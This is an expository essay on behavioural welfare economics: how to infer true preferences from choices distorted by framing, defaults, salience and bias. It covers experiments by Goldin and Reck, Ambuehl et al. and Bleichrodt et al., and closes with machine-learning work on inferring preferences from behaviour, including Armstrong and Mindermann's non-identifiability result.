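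This protects people from economists who claim to know what they secretly want. If Norman never orders salad in any setting, Bernheim would not accept that he prefers it but always orders something else out of habit. But it also means the rule can rank options wrongly when the same error affects every choice. If the fruit were behind the tall cake stand every day, Ana would always take cake, and someone who saw only her choices would conclude that cake was better for her.

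### What a population prefers

Economists can rarely watch one person choose in every context, as in Ana's case. They usually have data on many people who each chose once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to use such data to estimate the preferences of people whose choices do not depend on the frame, even without knowing who they are.

Suppose the cafeteria serves only cake and fruit, and the director decides at random each day which goes in front. When cake is in front, 70 percent of customers take cake. When fruit is in front, 40 percent do. Assume that nobody would take cake only when it is behind the fruit. Then the 40 percent who take cake from behind the fruit would also take it from the front, so they always take cake. The 30 percent who take fruit from behind the cake always take fruit. The remaining 30 percent take whatever is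 in front.

So 70 percent of customers choose consistently, and 40 of those 70, or 57 percent, prefer cake. In general, if a share *a* takes cake when fruit is in front and a share *b* takes cake when cake is in front, the share of consistent choosers who prefer cake is

*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The display does not change which food a customer prefers.
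- Customers who see one display are like those who see the other, as they will be on average if the director picks the display at random.
- Customers who choose the same food under both displays prefer that food.
- Nobody defies the display.

The third assumption fails if some other error affects choices under both displays. For example, customers who always take cake might all wish they had more self-control. Comparing the two displays would not reveal this, because the display does not cause their error.

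If some customers do defy the display, the estimate is too close to 50 percent. Suppose 10 percent do. They are counted in both the 40 percent who take cake from behind the fruit and the 30 percent who take fruit from behind the cake. Without them, 30 percent always take cake and 20 percent always take fruit, so 60 percent of consistent choosers prefer cake. The estimate of 57 percent is therefore a minimum.

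To extend it to all customers, one has to assume something about those who follow the display. If a share *p* of them prefer cake, the share of all customers who prefer cake is

0.40 + 0.30 × *p*.

The share of people who prefer cake is 40 percent if none of those swayed by the display prefer it and 70 percent if all of them do. It is 57 percent only if they prefer cake as often as consistent choosers do, which means that being swayed by the display is unrelated to which food a person prefers.

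That could be true if some people are more easily swayed than others, whatever they are choosing. It would probably be false if people ignore the display when they care a lot about the outcome. Suppose most fruit-lovers have only a mild preference, while cake-lovers feel strongly. The fruit-lovers would then be more likely to take whatever is in front, so cake-lovers would be overrepresented among the consistent choosers.

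Goldin and Reck suggest looking for something that makes people less sensitive to the frame without changing what they prefer, such as a simpler form or more time to decide. They illustrate this with invented figures for an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. In the example, 65 percent of customers allow this if they have to opt out, and 40 percent if they have to opt in. By the same formula, 75 percent of customers are consistent, and 53 percent of those are willing to share. An easier process then makes another 20 percent of customers consistent, but only a quarter of them are willing to share, so it would have been wrong to assume that they were like the first group.

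The researchers also applied the method to real data from an American health care and insurance firm, which began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1 percent of new employees joined the plan, and afterwards 85.9 percent did. If nobody defied the default, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to join. What Goldin and Reck could conclude about all employees depended on what else they assumed:

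| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| Some employees may defy the default | 35% to 100% |
| Nobody defies the default | 49% to 86% |
| Also, employees who follow the default have the same preferences as the others | 78% |
| Instead, they have the same preferences as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| Instead, among similar employees, those who care less about the outcome follow the default | 69% |

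The estimate of 78 percent is probably too high, because groups where more employees chose consistently also had more who preferred to join. The other two point estimates are close enough to suggest that most employees wanted a pension. Employees who were likely to leave within two years were less keen on one, which makes sense because they would have lost the employer's contributions.

All these figures depend on the assumption that every employee prefers one of the two options. Some of those who followed the default may have been like Sunstein's Mary, who prefers whichever health plan she already has, and the enrolment figures would look the same. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that someone who thinks such people have no preference worth counting should report only the estimate for consistent choosers. For the cafeteria, that would mean reporting that 57 percent of consistent customers prefer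 cake and saying nothing about the preferences of the 30 percent of customers who chose inconsistently.

### The compound-interest experiment

A cashier could learn that Ana had overlooked the fruit by asking her one question. When people misunderstand a financial product, it is harder to tell how much of their choice comes from the misunderstanding and how much from their preferences. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) designed an experiment to separate the two.

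The researchers asked people the most they would pay for investments that would pay out later, and described each investment in two ways. In Bernheim's example, one description is $10 invested at 6 percent a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and the other is $24 in 15 days. The two are the same apart from rounding, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97. The researchers did not tell participants that the descriptions matched.

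Suppose Norman would pay up to $18 for the promise of $24 in 15 days, but only $14 when the same investment is described using compound interest. To Bernheim, the difference alone doesn't show that one figure is wrong, because the descriptions might have led Norman to think about different aspects of the investment. But if Norman also fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim sets aside the $14 and keeps the $18, because understanding "$24 in 15 days" doesn't require knowledge of compound interest.

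The gap between the valuations is then the most the misunderstanding could cost him. If the price is $15, Norman turns down an investment worth $18 to him and loses $3. His loss approaches the full $4 as the price gets closer to $14. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that includes both valuations, his average loss is proportional to the square of the gap, because a wider gap makes a bad decision both more likely and more costly.

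The researchers used this measure to find out whether financial education helps. They adapted a video lesson on compound interest from a popular investment guide. In one experiment, participants in the main treatment only watched the video. In another, they watched it in three parts, each followed by practice problems and automatic feedback on their answers. All participants then valued the paired investments and took a test on compound interest.

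By two common measures of education, both versions seemed to work about equally well. Both raised test scores and led people to value investments with compound interest more highly, which should help because people tend to underestimate how fast such investments grow. But only the version with practice and feedback brought the paired valuations closer together on average. Ambuehl and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2022 published version of the study.

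To see why, Ambuehl and colleagues tested parts of the video separately. One version kept the rhetoric, such as a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe, but dropped most of the teaching. It raised valuations about as much as the full video but hardly changed test scores. A version with the teaching but not the rhetoric raised test scores about as much as the full video but had little effect on valuations. Without practice, people learned something about compound interest and became keener on it, but they did not apply what they learned to their valuations. Even people who had already overestimated compound growth raised their valuations, which made their errors worse.

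The participants may also have had other biases, such as giving too little weight to the future or doubting that the experimenters would pay them. Either would lower both valuations of an investment, and the researchers show that, under certain conditions, it would lower them by roughly the same proportion. The gap between the valuations would then be the wrong size in dollars, but researchers could still use it to compare lessons. Averaging the gaps across people requires a further assumption, because those who misunderstand interest may also be more prone to other biases.

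### Payouts and rates of return

Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts part of Bernheim and Rangel's framework. He agrees that leaving some options unranked does not require an inner rational agent, and he concedes that it was unfair of him to call this "rather unhelpful" earlier. But he objects to setting aside mistaken choices. He considers this a kind of preference purification, because saying that Norma would have taken the red box if she had reasoned correctly appeals to a latent preference. He does not object to the box example itself, because Norma clearly wants a certain fruit and is wrong about where it is.

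Bernheim replies that his concept of error covers only matters of fact and logic, not what people want. Johanna Thoma also defends the framework, arguing that informed reasoning could start from a person's current interests.

Sugden thinks the compound-interest experiment is a harder case. He accepts that the two investments have the same consequences, and that anyone who values them differently is inconsistent. But he denies that the payout is the correct way to describe an investment and the rate of return an incorrect way. Investment firms use both in public advertising. He compares the two descriptions to two languages, and the rules of compound interest to a way of translating between them. A person who cannot translate may give a different answer in each language, but that does not show which answer is wrong.

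Bernheim replies that he and his co-authors assume only that people care about the size of the immediate and delayed payments. Sugden answers that if this means people care about the cash flow, it would be equally true that they care about the rate of return, since both describe the same payments.

Bernheim's argument is stronger. Most people care about the rate of return because of the money it brings. At 6 percent a day, compounded daily, a $10 investment pays about $24 after 15 days. Someone who ignores compounding would expect $19, because 15 days at 60 cents a day comes to $9. If she offers a low price because she expects $19, she is wrong about a fact, just as Norma was wrong about the pears.

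*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) suggests a way to test whether the two descriptions are on a par. People who know only the interest rate might pay to find out the final payout, while people who know the payout might pay nothing to find out the rate. This behavior would suggest that the payout is what people care about, and that they know they are missing something when they see only the rate.

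Sugden's stronger objection is that people may not work out a payout at all. In a model of rational choice, Norma would first identify the future payments and then decide how much they are worth to her today. Sugden doubts that anyone untrained in finance thinks in these two steps. Norma may just find 6 percent a day attractive and name a price. In that case she has no false belief about the payout for an economist to correct. He complains that Ambuehl and co-authors tested what people knew about compound interest, but not how they arrived at their valuations.

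The experiment's results give this objection some support. The video with the teaching removed raised valuations but left test scores almost unchanged, so at least some valuations probably did not come from a calculation. Asking participants what they expected each investment to pay, and whether they used that figure to set their price, would help separate those who miscalculated from those who did not calculate.

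Even for those who miscalculated, the price they would pay for $24 in 15 days may depend on other features of the context, such as whether they have just been thinking about their bills. Bernheim accepts this, and his method allows the remaining choices to depend on context. If Norman understands the offer both times but would pay $16 for the $24 on one occasion and $18 on another, the method gives a range of $16 to $18.

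## Model the error and correct for it

Setting aside mistaken choices doesn't help when the same error affects every choice, as it would if the tall cake stand hid the fruit from Ana every day. But someone who knew how the stand affected what she noticed could still try to work out what she would have taken without it.

An economist who uses this second method keeps all the choices. She assumes that the person has a latent preference and that a specific distortion affects how it turns into choices. She writes both as formulas with unknown numbers and finds the numbers that best fit what the person chose. Then she gives the distortion's numbers the values they would have for someone who made no errors, and calculates what the person would choose without the distortion. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden calls the appeal to latent preferences a "common escape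 route" for economists faced with context-dependent choices.

### Choice with frames

Economists usually describe a choice problem by listing the available options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe it as a pair, (*A*, *f*), where *A* is the set of options and *f* is the frame, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. This lets them model how the frame affects what someone chooses from the same set.

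In one of their models, a person gives each option a value, and the default gets a bonus. The person keeps the default unless another option is worth more than the default's value plus the bonus. In the mug experiment, keeping the mug is the sellers' default, while choosers have no default. The model therefore assumes that *c* = 0 in the earlier equations and takes the choosers' figure as the mug's true value, though the data cannot confirm that assumption.

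Another of their models concerns attention. Suppose a cafeteria customer, Ben, always notices cake first, then fruit, then yoghurt. He likes fruit best, then yoghurt, then cake. He takes the dish he likes best among those he has noticed, but when he is in a hurry he notices only one, so he takes cake if there is any.

If the director knows how many dishes Ben looked at each time, she can use his choices between pairs to recover both the order in which he notices the dishes and the order in which he prefers them. He takes the dish he notices first when he looks at only one, and the dish he prefers when he looks at both. This gives a complete ranking of fruit, yoghurt and cake. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank fruit above yoghurt but leave cake unranked, because Ben sometimes takes cake over each of the others and sometimes doesn't.

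The director couldn't work out Ben's preferences if she didn't know how many dishes he had looked at. Another customer might notice fruit first, then yoghurt, then cake, but like cake best, then fruit, then yoghurt. Over time he would take the same dishes from the same displays as Ben. Salant and Rubinstein point out that the order in which a customer notices dishes and the order in which he likes them play identical roles in such data, even though only the second is a preference.

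Ben's choices could also show that the model is wrong. Salant and Rubinstein list three conditions that his choices must meet. For example, if he takes fruit over yoghurt when he looks at both, then when he has looked at everything in a larger display that includes fruit, he must never take yoghurt. If his choices meet all three conditions, they fit the model, but the director still has to assume that what he takes after looking at everything is what he truly prefers.

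Even a correct model and a visible frame may not be enough to recover a person's preferences. Salant and Rubinstein also describe a person who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. His choices reveal which options pass his threshold, but not which of those he values most. A planner who wanted to list the better ones first could not learn from his choices which they were.

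### Correcting a patient's answers

Doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient may have answered a survey about what risks he would take with his health, but his answers may contradict one another. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed a way to correct such answers and use them.

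They think decisions should follow expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To describe how people actually answer surveys, they use Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give more weight to losses, and distort the probabilities.

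Surveys can measure the utility of a health state in two ways, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In the first, a patient considers a state such as chronic back pain and chooses a gamble between full health and death that would be equally good. If he chooses a gamble with a 90 percent chance of full health, expected utility theory puts the utility of back pain at 0.9. In the second, the patient is given the gamble and names an equally good state of health. If his answers were consistent, he would name back pain when given the 90 percent gamble, but people usually name something milder.

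Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to loss aversion. In the first method, the patient imagines having back pain and risking death to escape it, so death looks like a loss. Let *u* be the utility of back pain, *p* the chance of full health he asks for, and *λ* the extra weight he gives to losses. If he doesn't distort the probabilities, the possible gain balances the possible loss when

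*p*(1 − *u*) = *λ*(1 − *p*)*u*,

which gives

*u* = *p* / (*p* + *λ*(1 − *p*)).

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimated a median *λ* of 2.25 from an experiment with 25 graduate students. With *λ* = 2.25 and *p* = 0.9, the utility of back pain is 0.8. In the second method, the patient has no sure state to lose, so loss aversion doesn't affect the answer. The patient matches the same gamble with a state worth 0.9, which is milder than back pain.

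To correct the answers, the analyst keeps the utility of 0.8 and sets *λ* to 1, which can change the treatment. Suppose an operation would cure the pain but has a 15 percent risk of killing the patient, so its expected utility is 0.85. A doctor who took the patient's first answer at face value would value living with back pain at 0.9 and not operate, while one who corrected it to 0.8 would operate. If the patient had asked for a 90 percent chance because he really minded dying that much, the correction would expose him to a risk he would have refused.

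The full model has two more numbers, which describe how the patient distorts the probabilities of gains and of losses. When all three numbers equal 1, prospect theory becomes expected utility theory. With enough answers from the patient, an analyst could estimate the numbers from those answers. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead used values suggested by earlier work on prospect theory, so their correction assumes that the patient resembles other people.

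In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, takes this as evidence that loss aversion causes the discrepancy. He doesn't think it shows that the corrected figures are closer to anyone's true utilities, because that depends on how they define true utility. One could also make the methods agree by treating the answers to the first method as correct and adjusting the answers to the second.

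Sugden gives the example of winning a competition and choosing between €100 and a 50–50 chance of €250 or nothing. You might think of both prizes as gains. Or you might think of the €100 as already yours and the gamble as an even chance of losing it or gaining another €150, which makes the gamble look worse. Sugden compares these two ways of thinking to the picture that people can see either as a vase or as two faces. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which way of thinking is correct.

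Bleichrodt and colleagues see the patient's inconsistent answers as a failure of the survey to measure his values, not as a sign that he is irrational. They would rather have an interviewer ask him to reconsider those answers, and they recommend the correction for cases where that is impossible. Health economists have continued to develop such methods. *The corrective approach* (2019) considers what these methods imply for quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are.

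### The Allais gambles

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that make it possible to follow the whole correction in a few lines. This version comes from Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard basis for expected utility theory:

| Situation | Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| 1 | Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
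| 2 | Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this pair. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, and $2,500,000 a utility of *u*. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

1 > 0.1*u* + 0.89,

so *u* is less than 1.1. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have

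0.1*u* > 0.11,

so *u* is more than 1.1. A person who follows the theory can choose Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4. As Infante and colleagues note, the theory does not say which of these pairs is more rational.

Prospect theory can explain the forbidden pair because it replaces each probability *p* with a weight *w*(*p*). Tversky and Kahneman used the formula

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

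and estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains. If γ were 1, each weight would equal the probability. At 0.61, the weights change quickly near 0 and 1 and slowly in between. In Situation 1, choosing the second gamble instead of the first lowers the chance of winning at least $500,000 from 100 to 99 percent, and the weight falls by about 0.088. In Situation 2, it lowers that chance from 11 to 10 percent, and the weight falls by only about 0.009. The same one-point drop in probability therefore matters about ten times as much when it means giving up a certainty.

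Suppose *u* is 1.3. The value of a gamble is the weight on winning at least $500,000, plus 0.3 times the weight on winning $2,500,000. For Gamble 2, this is 0.912 + 0.3 × 0.186, or about 0.967. To correct the distortion, the economist keeps the utilities and replaces the weights with the actual probabilities:

| Gamble | Value with distorted weights | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
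| Gamble 2 | 0.967 | 1.02 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.195 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.242 | 0.13 |

The model predicts that this person will choose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. After the correction, she should choose Gambles 2 and 4, so her preference for the sure $500,000 in the first situation was a mistake and her choice in the second was right.

Now suppose another person gets less from the extra money, so that *u* is 1.08. The model still predicts Gambles 1 and 4, since Gamble 2 is worth about 0.93 and Gamble 4 about 0.20. But after the correction, Gamble 2 is worth 0.998, slightly less than Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.108, slightly less than Gamble 3. This person should choose Gambles 1 and 3, so the mistake was in the second situation. The model predicts the same forbidden pair for any *u* between about 1.05 and 1.47, and the correction changes direction at 1.1. (Savage, who first chose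 Gambles 1 and 4 himself, later settled on 1 and 3.)

The economist therefore needs other choices to estimate *u*, and her estimate depends on the distortion she assumes. Suppose a woman says that $500,000 for sure is as good as a 94 percent chance of $2,500,000. If the economist assumes no distortion, *u* is 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06, which favours Gambles 1 and 3. But the formula gives a 94 percent chance a weight of only about 0.77, so *u* is about 1.29, which favours Gambles 2 and 4. The assumed distortion still affects which gambles come out ahead after the economist removes it, because she used it to estimate the utilities.

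It is hard to be confident about the distortion here. Tversky and Kahneman reported that their formula fitted well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, but the Allais gambles depend on the difference between 99 percent and certainty. The students also considered prizes of only a few hundred dollars. If the value of money grew as slowly between $500,000 and $2,500,000 as it did over those smaller prizes, *u* would be about 4.1, and the model would not predict the forbidden pair.

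In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found that expected utility theory described choices well except near certainty, where it failed for about 40 percent of participants. They strongly rejected prospect theory's probability weighting and found more support for a modified theory of disappointment aversion, in which people dislike a result that falls short of what they expected. If that theory is right, someone who takes the sure $500,000 may be avoiding a real disappointment, and an economist would need a reason to call that a mistake.

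### Acting as if the odds were different

Even if prospect theory predicted every choice, Infante and colleagues would deny that it had identified an error. A person who prefers Gambles 1 and 4 acts as if she misjudged the probabilities, but the question states them. If you asked her for the chance of winning nothing in Gamble 2, she would say 1 percent.

She would have made an error if she had believed in expected utility theory, tried to calculate the value of each gamble, and used the weights instead of the probabilities. Infante and colleagues think hardly anybody reasons this way. They argue that expected utility theory often predicts choices fairly well because people like larger prizes and better odds, not because people calculate expected utilities. When prospect theory predicts better, it describes the choices more accurately, but that doesn't show that people tried to calculate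 expected utilities and failed.

Sugden lists the psychological effects behind each theory. Expected utility theory allows for attraction to better outcomes, attraction to better odds, and dislike of risk. Prospect theory adds stronger responses to losses and to changes in probability near 0 and 1. Anyone who uses prospect theory to correct choices has to claim that the first three effects belong to a person's true preferences and the last two are biases. The fact that people show all five does not support that division.

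Experts disagree about which effects reflect true preferences and which are errors. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat much of a person's caution about gambles as a true preference, which they express through the utilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's model, people also become less sensitive to gains and losses as these get larger, and Sugden infers that Tversky and Kahneman would count this as a bias too. For modest sums, removing it as well would leave a person almost indifferent to risk. A careful saver's caution would be a preference under one correction and largely an error under the other, even if the two models predicted her choices equally well.

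Sugden also notes that Kahneman and Tversky, in their original article on prospect theory, called departures from expected utility theory "normatively unacceptable" and argued that people would normally correct them if they could. That would be a good reason to treat the departures as errors, but it is a prediction about people's behavior that the model cannot confirm.

An economist could also look for an actual error. Someone may be able to repeat that the chance is 1 percent but be unable to combine that figure with the prizes. To test for this, the economist could have people value sums of money that involve no risk but require the same arithmetic. If they undervalued these sums in the same way, they would probably be having trouble with the calculation. If they valued the sums correctly, the distortion would look more like an attitude to risk. Either result would be better evidence of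 whether there was an error than a closer fit to choices between gambles.

Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that many of their assumptions are "controversial, such as the very existence of true underlying preferences", but defend them as the best available when somebody has to decide using "quick and dirty data". That defence is reasonable for a doctor who cannot wake her patient, but it gives her no evidence that she has found what he truly prefers. Infante and colleagues suggest she could use the method only to make his answers consistent enough to act on, which they call regularisation.

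### Distorted attention and mistaken beliefs

*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) applies the same method to shopping. In its model, shoppers give too much weight to whichever feature of a product stands out most from the average of the products on offer.

Suppose a man values an ordinary wine at $60 and a better one at $75. In a shop they cost $10 and $20, so after subtracting the price, the ordinary wine gives him $50 of value and the better one $55. But the prices differ proportionally more than the qualities do, so he notices price more. If he gives quality only 60 percent of its proper weight, the ordinary wine seems to give him $36 − $10 = $26 of value and the better one $45 − $20 = $25, so he buys the ordinary one. A restaurant charges $40 more for each, so the prices are $50 and $60, and quality stands out instead. If he gives price only 60 percent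 of its proper weight there, the ordinary wine seems to give him $60 − $30 = $30 of value and the better one $75 − $36 = $39, so he orders the better one.

With enough choices, an economist can estimate how much weight the buyer would give to price and quality if neither stood out. In this example, he would prefer the better wine in both places. Bordalo and colleagues treat those constant weights as the rational ones. The model may predict his purchases well, but he could reply that a $20 wine is extravagant at home and an ordinary wine is a waste of a dinner out. The economist would then have to decide whether the buyer's weights shift by mistake or because he has good reason to want different wines in the two places.

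Errors are easier to identify when they concern facts. Infante and colleagues describe a method by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin for inferring people's beliefs from their bets. It assumes that people prefer more money to less, and a higher chance of winning to a lower one. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, and a gambler is indifferent between winning $10 if the next toss is tails and a known 60 percent chance of winning $10. This implies that he thinks tails has a 60 percent chance. Since the actual chance is 50 percent, Kőszegi and Rabin would call this a revealed mistake in beliefs, and would work out how he would have bet knowing the true odds.

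This correction more clearly fixes an error than the correction to the Allais gambles does, because hardly anyone doubts that the gambler wants the $10 whichever way the coin lands, and many people do expect a run of heads to end. But he might simply enjoy betting on tails, and then he would make the same choice with a correct belief. Asking him how likely tails is would help to tell these cases apart. Correcting the belief also leaves his other preferences unchanged, including any that depend on context.

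### Inferring preferences and biases together

Bleichrodt and colleagues decide in advance which distortion is at work, but machine learning researchers have tried to infer it partly from the data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that calculates how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases is, given what someone did.

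Programs that learn preferences often assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Evans and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. The program may predict his smoking perfectly and infer that he values it. They therefore allowed for two systematic errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In one example, a reward *d* days away is worth 1 / (1 + *d*) of what it would be worth today. A person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 seems worth only $55. But she would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

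Evans and colleagues illustrate this with people who walk around a small map looking for lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. She is "naive" because she did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", meaning that she foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

Alice's walk reveals more about her preferences than her final choice does. Suppose she discounts each option by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to it, and that when she sets out, the doughnuts are three steps away and the café is five. She heads for the café, so its value divided by 6 must be more than the doughnuts' value divided by 4. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the café is two steps further on. She stops for doughnuts, so the café's value divided by 3 must be less than the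 doughnuts' full value. The café is therefore worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnuts. The program makes the same kind of inference, but it also allows for different rates of discounting and some random behaviour.

The program can also allow for several explanations at once. Beth's longer route passes a noodle shop that may be closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program starts with a probability for each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases. It multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that combination would take the observed route, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

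The walkers were imaginary, so the researchers had no independent record of their preferences and compared the program's conclusions with those that people drew. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated temptation as the best explanation for a walk like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for one like Beth's.

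In the second experiment, participants knew nothing about the walker's past or knowledge. Thirty-one people wrote explanations for a walk like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. For each walk, people and the program produced the same three leading explanations. Both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. For example, people suggested that Alice didn't know about a closer branch of the doughnut shop, or that she liked the second branch better.

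The third experiment tested whether people would infer a preference that went against the walker's most frequent choice. Fifty participants saw someone go to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by a route that avoided temptation. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants thought the walker did. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as a random slip.

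The 54 percent figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it does not show that most people would favour the café. The first two experiments give better evidence that the program explains behaviour the way people do. But people and the program could share the same assumptions and both be wrong about someone's preferences. Evans and colleagues recognise this problem and say that finding alternatives to human judgement for evaluating such programs is a priority for further research.

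The program also has to start with an assumption about which influences are biases. It can infer that Alice discounts steeply or hardly at all, but it always treats her values before discounting as her true preferences, so it cannot infer that she truly prefers doughnuts when she is near them and the café when she is far away. Read and van Leeuwen's office workers ordered fruit for the following week and then took chocolate. The program would infer that they wanted fruit and gave in to temptation. If they had never much wanted the fruit, more data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the program cannot represent a preference that changes with the context.

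## Check whether the choices fit only one answer

A preference is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely under stated assumptions. The preference of Ben, the hurried cafeteria customer, is identifiable from his purchases and a record of how many dishes he looked at, but not from his purchases alone.

Even if everyone has a latent preference, whether their choices reveal it depends on what the observer already knows about how they choose.

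### Three explanations of one customer

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, a numerical score for each thing the person might do in each situation, which stands for what the person wants. The other is a decision procedure, which turns the reward function into choices and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the person does in each situation. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the procedure and π the policy, then

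*p*(*R*) = π,

and the observer has to work back from π to *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so a shortage of data cannot be the problem.

Take Clara, a customer who always chooses whichever of cake and fruit is in front. Three explanations fit everything she does:

| Explanation | Score for the dish in front | Score for the dish behind | How she chooses |
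|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the higher score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the lower score |
| Indifferent to reward | 0 | 0 | Takes the dish in front, whatever the scores |

If Clara is rational, she wants whatever food is in front and always gets it. If she is anti-rational, she dislikes that food and always makes the worst choice by her own standards. If she ignores reward, she may not care what she eats. The same method works for anyone, because an observer can give a score of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

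The director may suspect that Clara really prefers fruit and takes cake only because she sees it first. That explanation fits her choices, but so does one in which she really prefers cake. Every reward function fits every policy, because some decision procedure would always produce that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of this trivial. Without an assumption about Clara's decision procedure, then, her choices do not rule out any preference.

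Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling all of Clara's scores would change neither her choices nor her preferences. Someone who has never seen her choose yoghurt doesn't know how much she likes it, but could put some on sale and see whether she chooses it. Adding new situations does not remove the ambiguity between reward and procedure, because the procedure could go wrong in those too.

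Someone who doesn't know a person's reward function can serve that person badly. Suppose a friend has to bring Clara either cake or fruit for lunch and knows nothing about which she wants. Whichever he brings, she may have wanted the other. Tossing a coin halves his expected loss in the worst case, and he can't do better than that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy, some reward function makes it fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

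The competing explanations can be ordinary. In one of their examples, a poker player holds a hand that will lose only if her opponent has two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be treating his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions, and in both she acts sensibly on her beliefs.

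Watching her play when she knows his cards would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who interprets such evidence already assumes something about how people decide. Seeing the steps of her reasoning would also help, if we could be sure what each step meant.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

One could object that nobody would take the anti-rational explanation of Clara seriously. Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simpler ones. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

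Any program that produces both a procedure and a reward function can produce the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the procedure to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational one, for example, the programmer adds "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then take the highest score". All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

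Reversing the signs works on sensible explanations too. Suppose the director concludes that Clara prefers fruit but is swayed by the display. In the mirror image, Clara prefers cake, and her procedure reverses the sign of every score. This explanation predicts the same choices and takes only a few more characters to write down, so the director has almost no reason to favour one over the other on grounds of simplicity.

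Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Looking for the simplest reward function alone does not solve it either, because no reward function is simpler than one that gives everything a score of 0.

The theorem that every reward function fits every policy needs no further assumptions. The claims about simplicity are less firm because they depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which instructions such as reversing a sign are short. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and someone could invent one in which the correct explanation of Clara is the single character 0, making it the simplest.

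Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are much more complex than the ones in the table, but they offer this only as a conjecture. They support it by listing what a sensible explanation has to specify. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to give the size of this effect for each person and good, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

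Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, a sensible explanation may be about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity still gives no reason to choose the sensible one.

### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about how likely different reward functions are and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They infer that people must share some such assumptions, because people constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses and often agree.

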